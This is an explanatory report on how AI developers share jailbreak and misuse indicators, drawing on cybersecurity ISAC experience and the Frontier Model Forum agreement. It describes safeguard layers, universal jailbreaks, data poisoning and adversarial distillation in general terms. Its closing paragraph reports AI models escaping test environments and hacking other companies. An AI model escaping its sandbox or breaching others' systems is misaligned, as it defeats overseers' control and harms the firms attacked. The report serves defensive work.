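# Sharing jailbreak and misuse indicators across AI developers

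## What are jailbreak and misuse indicators, and why would developers share them?

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the models from helping with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Attackers keep finding ways past these safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. A jailbreak indicator is a record that helps someone else recognise a jailbreak. It can be as narrow as the exact text of one prompt or as broad as a general description of a technique. A misuse indicator is a sign of who is misusing a model or how, such as an account, a payment method, a network address or a pattern of behaviour.

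Every large developer gathers such records about its own models. Banks, hospitals and energy companies share comparable records about cyberattacks through their sectors' information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Whether AI developers and the companies that build products on their models should do the same depends partly on what a developer can observe when someone attacks its model, which in turn depends on how its safeguards work.

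### The safeguards around a deployed model

Developers layer several safeguards because none is reliable alone. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Forum, describes the usual layers.

Refusal training acts on the model itself. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests it should decline. This changes the model's responses without removing the underlying capability, so a request the model refuses when stated plainly may succeed if someone rewords it or breaks it into steps. Newer models are better at refusing such requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests on an in-house set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.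 Other layers would still need to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that read prompts or outputs and block or flag those they classify as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic developed to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads each answer together with the question, since some answers look harmless on their own. A check that uses little computing power screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, whereas its predecessor had refused 0.38%. Low rates matter because some flags are false positives, harmless requests wrongly blocked. A developer can choose to tolerate more false positives, as Anthropic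 did for its model Claude Fable 5 by widening what it calls the "safety margin", the probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifier blocks out of caution.

Account and access checks are based on who the user is. Developers can verify identities, reserve some abilities for vetted customers and treat suspicious accounts more strictly. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

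In log review, developers store exchanges and later search them for patterns that the live checks missed. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow, and many users would rather nobody kept or read their conversations.

A developer sees different things depending on which safeguard fails. If refusal training fails but a classifier catches the output, the developer has time to study the blocked exchange and the account behind it. It can end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in serious cases, go to the police. If every live check fails, the conversation looks ordinary to the developer, which may learn of the failure weeks later from its logs, an outside researcher or a public post.

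A jailbreak report that the affected developer has checked is much more useful to competitors than an unverified claim. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic reviewed the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. A search of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous material. The company added that overcoming a model's refusals does not disable the separate safeguards around it. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but no other developer could have done the search, because only Anthropic holds the logs.

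### Signs of a technique and signs of an actor

Many jailbreaks are too minor to be worth a warning to other companies. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues define them more strictly, as strategies that consistently bypass safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a given domain. In a bounty programme, they invited testers to try to get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. The testers found four jailbreaks for an older system that drew answers to all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, after 27 hours of work on average. They found one for a redesigned system, after 100 hours, and none for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the programme did break an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated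 tools, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust.

Developers are interested in sharing partly because a universal jailbreak takes a lot of work to find but very little to copy. An attacker who has spent 100 hours finding one will want to use it more than once, and a developer who hears about it doesn't have to repeat the search.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they reduce the model's ability. Two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A good jailbreak indicator would therefore record both the safeguard failure and the quality of the answers.

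Jailbreak indicators describe techniques, whereas misuse indicators mostly point to actors. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) classes jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, and threat actors and cyber-threat indicators as threats. It describes threats as aimed at unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, so a customer who simply asks a model for help with a scam, and gets it, fits that category less easily.

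A description of a technique helps another developer only if the technique works on that developer's model, and it loses most of its value once every developer has blocked the technique. A sign of an actor can help even where the technique fails, since the same person may come back with a different one. However, that person can become harder to recognize by opening new accounts and paying with new cards. Signs of actors can also help reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single exchange. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users can evade some classifiers by dividing a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or among several accounts. If those accounts are with different companies, none of the companies can see the whole task unless they share what they have seen.

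Jailbreak and misuse indicators also raise different privacy and legal concerns. A developer can usually describe a jailbreak technique without describing anyone who used it, although exact prompts may contain names and private matters. Misuse indicators such as payment records and network addresses concern particular people, who may be innocent. A mistaken misuse indicator could shut one customer out of several companies' services at once, whereas a mistaken jailbreak indicator causes a few needless refusals spread over many users. Privacy law therefore applies much more strictly to records about people.

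### Sharing, reporting and responding

Suppose that on Monday developer A finds that a customer has used a new jailbreak to get detailed help with malware. A closes the account and begins to retrain its classifier. On Wednesday the same customer tries the same jailbreak on developer B's model. Without a warning from A, B may not notice the attack. But if A sent B a record of the incident on Tuesday, B can test the jailbreak on its own model, add examples of it to its classifier's training data, search its logs for earlier uses and watch for the customer's payment details. B can then benefit from A's discovery with little more effort than it takes to send a message.

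The Frontier Model Forum brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse, and A may do all three in the same week. Incident response is A's work to close the account, look for the cause and repair the damage. It happens in real time and falls mainly to A's own technical, legal and security staff. Incident reporting is notifying a public authority when the event is serious enough to meet a legal threshold. It follows the event, runs in one direction and is usually compulsory. A's message to B is information sharing, an ongoing and generally voluntary exchange in which every party both gives and receives information to help prevent the next attack. Developers can also share near misses and false alarms, which fall below most reporting thresholds.

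The distinction matters in practice. The brief argues that a company will rationally limit what it shares if joining a sharing forum exposes it to reporting duties. The Forum represents large developers, which have their own reasons to keep regulators out of voluntary sharing. The argument is still plausible, since a firm that expects to be penalised for what it discloses has good reason to disclose less.

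### When a shared record helps

B gains from A's record only if four conditions hold.

The attack has to transfer, meaning that an attack made for A's model also works against B's. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warned in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that attacks may not transfer well even between versions of one model, where companies adapt it locally or update it continually, and that fixes may not transfer either.

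B also has to be able to act on the record. If the record contains only a prompt, B has to guess which safeguard it defeated and what the model produced. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "low-value noise", information that arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient. Even when the record is clear, the flaw may be hard to fix. Musser and colleagues pointed out that fixing a flaw in a model can require retraining it, which sometimes worsens its performance on harmless inputs, and that some flaws may not be fixable. Classifiers ease this problem because a developer can update one without retraining the model it protects.

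Timing also matters. In the example, B has a single day. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls for sharing systems to put speed and usefulness before completeness. It notes that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months as models change.

Finally, the record must not leak. A record detailed enough for B to test its own model may be detailed enough for an attacker to use, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions against "creating roadmaps for malicious actors". Gekker and colleagues would treat the sharing system itself as a high-value asset that needs strong protection. Under the draft scale that Anthropic has proposed for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, a leak can raise a jailbreak's grade even if nothing else about it has changed. One of the scale's four components is how easily an attacker could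 obtain the technique. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on that component, while a public one gets the maximum score.

The four conditions are hard to satisfy together. A more detailed record is easier to act on but more dangerous if it leaks. Checking a record makes it more trustworthy but means B receives it later.

### From the 2018 proposal to the 2026 ranking

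Before today's chatbots existed, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford, suggested ISACs as a loose model for AI. Its appendix proposed sharing mainly information about powerful or hazardous capabilities, and only with organisations that met certain criteria, such as having established security routines or consenting to random inspection. The same appendix left questions about sharing attacks for later research. It asked whether and how organisations that test their own systems by attacking them could pass the lessons on to others with similar weaknesses without informing bad actors. It also asked whether researchers who find a flaw in an AI system should tell the affected parties privately before publishing.

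In July 2022, when the workshop behind the report by Musser and colleagues took place, organisations that noticed attacks on their AI systems rarely told anyone else, and no specialised, trusted forum existed for doing so. Several participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges, and blamed bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers for the lack of them. The report recommended that organisations deploying AI pursue sharing arrangements, from informal meetings to a dedicated body. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a sharing agreement in March 2025.

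By 2026 information sharing stood near the top of at least one list of priorities. Gekker and colleagues ranked "information and incident sharing" second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among the things that could improve AI security. They began with five interviews, from which they drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to a much steeper scale, on which a 4 counts as 10 and a 5 as 100, and took the average. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would need, and the researchers counted the efforts already under way. The last step was a formula:

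cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Both ranks overstate the panel's enthusiasm for a pool among developers, because the published item merges three projects that the experts scored separately. The second-place rank for importance comes from a project on governments giving AI companies intelligence about threats, which averaged 46.75. The project closest to a developers' pool, better organisational infrastructure for sharing such as an ISAC for AI, came seventh with 37.89. The cost-effectiveness rank comes from a project on protocols for reporting incidents, which scored 0.59. The ISAC-like project scored 0.08, and the top project, a public hub of security resources, scored 2.29. Under the formula, a score as low as 0.08 means that the experts thought the work was hard, that others were already doing it, or both.

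The importance ranks are fragile. On the steeper scale, if one person in a panel of fourteen changes a 4 to a 5, the average rises by about 6.4 points, so two such changes would lift the ISAC-like project from seventh place to first. Its place among the ten most important of 68 projects is firmer evidence that practitioners want such a body. But they scored it as a defence against model theft, insiders and foreign intelligence services as well as misuse, and jailbreaks are only part of that.

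## What has cybersecurity gained from pooling indicators?

American industries have run ISACs for more than two decades, so anyone planning one for AI has plenty of experience to draw on. Because ISAC members share information mostly in private, researchers and government auditors have concentrated on indicator lists that anyone can download or buy, and on an exchange run by the US government. They have learned a good deal about the quality of the information but much less about how many attacks it stopped.

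### How an ISAC works

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) began in 1998, when President Bill Clinton directed a national coordinator to encourage companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids, to create one. It would collect and analyse companies' reports, combine them with government information and send the results back to industry. Clinton envisaged one center for the whole private sector, but companies organised by industry instead, and by 2018 there were more than 20 ISACs, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018). In 2015 President Barack Obama encouraged companies that fit no traditional sector to form a looser kind of body, the information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO). Some ISAOs serve an industry, such as sport or legal services, and others serve a region or address a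 particular problem.

Most ISACs are non-profits that companies join voluntarily. The best known, the financial sector's FS-ISAC, had 7,000 members in October 2017, from the largest banks to small credit unions. Members may share accounts of incidents, newly found vulnerabilities or advice on defence, but they most often share indicators of compromise, which are traces that an attack leaves behind. An indicator might be the network (IP) address of an attacker's server, a web domain used for fraud or the hash of a malicious file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. ISAC staff combine these with material from governments and public sources, and send members alerts and regular reports.

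*Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Treasury OIG, 2026), by the US Treasury's Office of Inspector General, describes how the department handles the indicators it receives. Its security operations center feeds them into a platform that tags each one with its source, and another tool searches current and past network records for matches. The center also writes its own warnings, which a second Treasury office passes on to banks. It finished one on 30 December 2024, and the banks received the indicators on 3 January. A four-day delay may be reasonable over a holiday, but many malicious addresses and files are in use for less time than that.

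Senders use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels, to specify how widely recipients may share their information. The auditors reviewed all 122 products that the two Treasury offices shared in 2023 and 2024, and nearly all carried the amber label.

| TLP label | Who may see the information | Treasury products, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | 0 |
| Amber+Strict | The recipient's own organisation | 1 |
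| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients | 111 |
| Green | Peers and partners in the same sector or community, but not the public | 8 |
| Clear | Anyone | 2 |

If AI developers used the same labels, a developer that received a jailbreak record marked amber could warn the companies that build products on its model, but not if the record was marked amber+strict. The labels are not technically enforced, and ISACs rely on their membership terms to make recipients comply.

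### What a shared record contains

Many security teams exchange indicators by email. When they want software to process indicators automatically, they use STIX, the standard format for describing threats. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical record, which has an identifier, a time stamp and the name of the organisation that produced it. The record names a piece of malware, gives the IP address of a server that controls it and labels the entry as an address to watch. It also includes a detection rule, a line of code that a network monitor can run to spot traffic of that kind.

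TAXII, the protocol that carries STIX records between machines, uses the same encrypted connections as ordinary websites. A producer can place records in a collection on a server for other organisations' software to fetch, or the server can push new records through a channel to all subscribers. The recipient's software can then extract the address and add it to a firewall's block list.

An IP address or file hash is easy to act on but goes out of date quickly. Changing one character in a malicious file gives it a new hash, and an attacker can rent a new server in minutes. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours. Blocking an old address can also harm an innocent customer who may later rent the same server, so many lists drop an address after 30 or 90 days.

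Descriptions of behaviour stay useful longer because attackers find it harder to change how they work. Jin and colleagues give the example of Locky and WannaCry, two ransomware programs from different years that both used the anonymity network Tor to communicate with their operators. A defender who had learned from Locky to look for unexplained Tor traffic might have noticed WannaCry, whereas a list of Locky's hashes would have been useless against it. An exact jailbreak prompt has much the same weakness as a file hash, because an attacker can reword it.

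STIX has fields for behaviour, but few producers fill them in. Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX objects released by ten public sources between 2014 and 2023. More than 90% were malware signatures or web addresses. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a detection rule, and over half presented their information as narrative text, which a person has to read and convert. Among the entries that named a threat actor, 19% had incorrect values in that field. Private groups may write fuller records, but a good format doesn't ensure good contents. If developers adopt a format for jailbreaks, contributors will probably fill in the easy fields and skip the rest.

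### How much the feeds cover

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of indicators. In one of the broadest comparisons, *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), researchers collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 of file hashes every hour for almost eight months, from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds came from public lists, commercial services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of organisations shared data. The researchers sorted the address feeds into six categories according to what the addresses had supposedly done, such as sending spam or scanning the internet for weak points. For each feed they calculated how much it offered that no other feed in its category did:

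exclusive contribution = indicators found only in this feed ÷ all indicators in this feed

The feeds overlapped very little. In the scanning category, 73% of addresses appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that had tried to guess passwords and over 97% in the other four categories. The researchers had collected most of the same feeds in 2016, with similar results.

The feeds overlap little, but combining them still leaves out most of the addresses that scan the internet. Li and colleagues checked nine scanning feeds against an independent record from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million unused addresses that receives almost no legitimate traffic. In three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million addresses scanning the internet, and the nine feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. Even among scanners that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's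 addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%.

Accuracy was harder to judge because nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses, so the researchers looked for entries that were obviously wrong. Of the 47 feeds, 33 included at least one address that could not have been reached over the internet at the time. Another check found addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, in 21 feeds. A company that automatically blocked everything on such a feed would cut its staff off from services they use every day. Larger feeds were not consistently more accurate or faster than small ones.

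Expensive feeds have the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two leading threat intelligence vendors in a market where the top firms charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. It compared the vendors' indicators for 22 hacking groups that both covered. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other.

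These results support pooling, since nearly every source had something the others lacked, but they also suggest that a large pool can still miss most attacks. Jailbreaks may be easier to cover than malicious internet addresses, which number in the millions. Testers who attacked Anthropic's classifiers needed dozens of hours to find each universal jailbreak, so there may be few enough of these for a handful of developers to collect a useful share. This is a guess that developers could test by comparing their records.

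### The US government's automated exchange

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is the US government's attempt at a pool that is free, fast and open to almost any organisation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run it since 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A participant sends a STIX record, software checks it for personal information and refers doubtful cases to a human reviewer, and the system removes the sender's identity and distributes the record in real time. The department's inspector general has audited AIS every two years. The latest audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025), gives these figures:

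| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators swung much more sharply, mostly because of two contributors. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined, and it supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. The yearly totals also combine separate collections, so an indicator in two of them may be counted twice. The tenfold rise in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of a similar rise in what defenders learned.

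Quality was already a concern when the programme was growing. In its audit of 2019 and 2020, DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the threat information it shared. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out doubtful ones. The Treasury's security operations center still stayed out of AIS in 2023 and 2024, and received the department's indicators through a threat intelligence aggregator instead. According to the center, Treasury OIG reports, the newer version still had too many indicators that nobody could act on. The center also complained that trusted partners passed on warnings without checking them, and that some proved harmless when investigated.

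The 2025 audit attributes the loss of participants to inadequate outreach by CISA. The Treasury's experience suggests that some organisations knew about AIS but decided it wasn't worth the effort. Those that stayed may be more satisfied. The non-federal participants whom DHS OIG interviewed called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations it approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

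AIS costs about $1 million a month to operate, or around $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. That is comparable to the cheaper subscriptions from leading commercial vendors. The true cost per user is lower, because some participants are ISACs that can pass the information on to their own members. CISA nonetheless told the auditors that it would weigh the programme's costs and benefits before deciding on its long-term future.

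### Why defenders prefer small groups

Security teams have plenty of indicators and too few people to examine them. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence and found that most cared more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every threat, so they chose sources with few false positives. One head of a security team said a commercial source had "negative value" because its alarms took time to investigate and were mostly false. An analyst at a bank said his team tended to ignore a trusted group that emailed constantly, but would probably look into a message from another source that wrote twice a year.

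Some of the fastest information came from peers. A team leader at an oil and gas company told researchers that a network of companies in its sector often had news before paid providers did. Sedenberg and Dempsey heard similar accounts in 16 interviews with practitioners and experts, and concluded that exchanges between government and industry may work best when they grow out of personal relationships.

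Trust of this kind is hard to extend to thousands of members. FS-ISAC began with advantages few other groups have. Many of its members were close together in New York, their security staff knew one another, and competing banks depended on each other as trading partners. As it grew, members formed smaller groups inside it. In 2016 the press reported that eight of the largest US banks had created their own group, one of a couple of dozen within or associated with FS-ISAC, according to Sedenberg and Dempsey.

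Knowing who sent a warning also seems to matter. Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's ISAC, told a 2026 conference that banks in the early FS-ISAC were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. She said members shared more once they could see who was contributing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). AIS removes names, which protects contributors but gives recipients less information for deciding whether to trust a record. Anderson's account is one leader's memory of one organisation, and some companies may share only if they can stay anonymous.

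Anderson also described FS-ISAC members helping one another recover from an attack, a benefit that a count of indicators would not capture. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran flooded the websites of large US banks with traffic and mistakenly hit a small Midwestern bank with a similar name. Other members sent staff to help it get running again.

Competition doesn't rule out sharing, either. Sedenberg and Dempsey note that antivirus companies agreed to exchange virus signatures and compete on usability and support instead. These companies were in a position closer to that of AI developers than the banks were, since attack detection was the product they sold. The preference for small groups may suit AI developers, because only a few companies train the most capable models. It would be a bigger problem for the many companies that build products on those models.

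### Whether pooling stops attacks

Counting the attacks that a pool prevented requires knowing what would have happened without it, and few studies come near this. The closest is an evaluation of the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group formed in March 2020 to fight online crime that exploited the pandemic. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition openly as researchers and tracked what happened to the web domains its members reported.

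More than 4,000 people and organisations signed up to the coalition within three months, but very few contributed. It admitted 738 users to its main group for submitting indicators, but only 47 of them submitted any, and ten people accounted for 90% of submissions. Security companies supplied most of the final list.

The coalition's checks then removed most of what the volunteers had found, and only 5.14% of the domains that users submitted reached the public block list. To keep false positives low, the coalition ran each domain through VirusTotal, a service that combines results from dozens of security scanners. It listed a domain if ten or more scanners flagged it as malicious and dropped it if fewer than four did. A small team of volunteers was supposed to review the rest. This did keep errors down, as the researchers judged only three domains in a sample of 250 from the list to be legitimate.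 But the rule favoured domains that many scanners already recognised over the new ones that a community might add. A jailbreak pool could easily make the same mistake if it accepted reports only after several developers had confirmed them.

The researchers also checked whether anyone had already acted against each domain when it appeared on the list, for example by suspending it or by warning users in their browsers. Someone had done so for 58.4% of all listed domains, but for only 25.1% of those related to the pandemic. The coalition was therefore ahead of existing defences on about three quarters of the listed domains of the kind it had been created to find. But these made up only between 1.4% and 3.6% of the list, which had drifted towards ordinary phishing.

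This is good evidence that a focused group can find threats that established defences miss, but weaker evidence that the group protected anyone. By May 2020 more than 60,000 network addresses had downloaded the list, but a download doesn't show whether the recipient blocked a domain or whether any of its users would otherwise have visited it. Li and colleagues faced the same limit, because they could measure what the feeds contained but saw little of how companies used them. They suggested that a company could judge a feed better by recording its own traffic, identifying the real incidents in it and checking how many the feed would have caught.

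AI developers could run that test more easily than most companies, because every request to a model they host passes through their own systems. A developer that receives a jailbreak record can first try the jailbreak against its existing safeguards. If it works, the developer can update its classifier and count how many later attempts the new version blocks that the old one would have let through.

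## What do AI developers share today, and through which bodies?

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel built for AI developers to exchange jailbreaks, a private one for its six members. Since 2025, governments and other companies have proposed or opened several more channels. Most of these deal with incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, and it is often unclear whether they would pass a jailbreak on to the other developers who could use the information.

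### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 and tasked it with setting up secure ways to share safety information among companies, governments and others. It started with material that members were already publishing. Anthropic had described several jailbreaks, and OpenAI had issued reports on how people misused its models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum held preliminary briefings on the main lessons and helped notify researchers at the other firms. Such briefings carry little commercial risk because the company has already decided to publish. They are most useful before publication, while other firms still have time to fix the same flaw, but the Forum has not said when it held them.

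Sharing unpublished material took more preparation. The Forum worked for about a year with its members' experts and lawyers to settle what the firms could exchange and what legal protection they needed. In March 2025, it announced that every member had signed a voluntary agreement.

Anything a member shares must fit one of three categories. "Vulnerabilities" include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. "Threats" include suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave. "Capabilities of concern" are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, acting autonomously or helping to develop a biological weapon. Under this last category, a developer can warn the others that its newest model can do something dangerous, even if no attack has occurred, so they have time to prepare safeguards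 before their own models reach the same level.

The agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It clearly covers a universal jailbreak that produces detailed weapons instructions, but probably not a trick that gets a model to write insults. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope lets it bring together the teams that work on those risks and give them information they need. Security teams tend to ignore sources that send them too much, which supports this argument.

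The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve detection systems, and develop indicators and profiles of threat actors |
| Model development | Train models to close known safety gaps, for example on synthetic data |
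| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and exercises in which testers attack the model |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study safety and enable independent evaluations |
| Internal guidance | Write safety policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Improve systems that detect anomalies, unauthorised access or misuse |
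| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

Suppose developer A sends developer B a new jailbreak under these terms. B may use it to test and strengthen its own safeguards, and may add any details about the attacker to a profile of them. Product planning and marketing are not permitted uses, so B may not use the record to learn what A's model can do and build a competing feature, or to tell customers that A's safeguards failed. These limits matter to A because a good jailbreak record reveals a lot about its model and how its safeguards behave. But the limits are hard to enforce because A can't see how B uses the record.

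Nothing in the Forum's public descriptions requires A to send the record or sets a deadline for sending it. The agreement removes some obstacles to sharing, but each company still decides whether to share.

### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum gave its fullest account of the results of its information-sharing in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, which the Forum said had supported their efforts to make their models safer. A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of known jailbreaks that a recipient can run against its own model, although the Forum doesn't describe the contents.

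Members also worked together on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing models. This work could reduce both false positives and missed attacks, because developers can compare which prompts they treat as harmful.

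In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called the results of the first year "promising" and reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of an improvement, and it has not published how many jailbreaks members exchanged, how long each took to reach other members, how many worked on a second company's model or how many safeguards changed as a result. One member could have supplied nearly all the shared material, as ten volunteers did in the COVID-19 coalition.

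Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a list of which jailbreaks worked on which models would help attackers. But the Forum could publish totals without revealing any techniques, as the US government does for Automated Indicator Sharing. The only evidence that sharing through the Forum works comes from the Forum itself. Members probably do exchange jailbreaks, since the Forum would have little reason to invent this, but it is unknown how much the exchange has improved anyone's safeguards.

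The repositories, test datasets and guidance the Forum mentions help developers train and test their models over weeks or months, but they are less help when an attacker moves from one company to another within days. The agreement allows urgent warnings about active attackers, and members may well send them, but the Forum's update doesn't mention any.

Membership also limits sharing. The six firms include several of the world's leading developers, but not xAI, Mistral, any Chinese company, or the many businesses that build products on the six firms' models. The Forum announced in February that it would run a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and later open further channels with governments and the rest of the industry. It was still working on this in May. In June, its executive director told a committee of the US House of Representatives that all six members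 were party to the agreement and mentioned no other parties (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

A pilot with other developers will test how well the Forum's approach works in a larger group. A seventh or eighth company would contribute reports of new attacks and more logs to search. But a working jailbreak could also leak from that company, and the original members would have to trust a firm that did not help draft the rules.

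### Sharing to stop distillation

The best-reported use of the Forum's channel against particular actors concerns business as much as safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors.

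Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it to another company's model on an industrial scale and against the terms of service. They send the teacher a very large number of questions and train the student on the answers. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the original cost.

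Most of the questions a competitor asks to copy a model may be harmless. There is no reason for a classifier to block a request to solve a maths problem, whether it comes from a pupil or from a competitor collecting a million solutions. The useful signs are therefore misuse indicators, especially the volume and pattern of an account's requests. A competitor can also spread its requests across several developers, which gives them another reason to compare records.

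The companies have a commercial reason to cooperate, since a competitor that distills their models can undercut them without paying for the research. They also have a safety argument. Meserole testified that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. He said a foreign rival could catch up faster, and hackers linked to its government could then use the better models against the United States. He also said that if the copier releases the distilled model openly, anyone can download it and use it without a developer watching, blocking requests or closing accounts.

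If Meserole is right, every account OpenAI closes to protect its revenue also makes it a little harder to produce a powerful model without safeguards. The effect depends on how much distillation speeds up the copier's progress. A well-funded Chinese developer might reach the same abilities later through its own research, in which case the closures would have delayed it. The copier could also add safeguards to the distilled model.

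In other cases, developers' commercial and safety interests differ. A company would lose money to a competitor that distilled its model even if the resulting model were perfectly safe. A criminal who jailbreaks a model to write malware is still a paying customer, and most of the harm falls on other people. The distillation work shows that fierce rivals can exchange signs of misuse when they all stand to lose from the same actor, but it is much weaker evidence that they will share information about jailbreaks as readily.

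Distillation also raises a question about the agreement's purpose. Fake accounts fit the Forum's category of threats, but competition authorities may take an interest when three leading sellers exchange information about which customers to shut out. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and especially for guidance on distillation.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance and its draft exchange

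A much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, launched on 27 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). It promotes openly available models and security tools, and any company, research group or government partner that wants to contribute can join. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Amazon joined that day, and NVIDIA lists tools from Microsoft among the members' contributions, so at least two companies appear to belong to both the alliance and the Forum.

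On the same day, the alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face.

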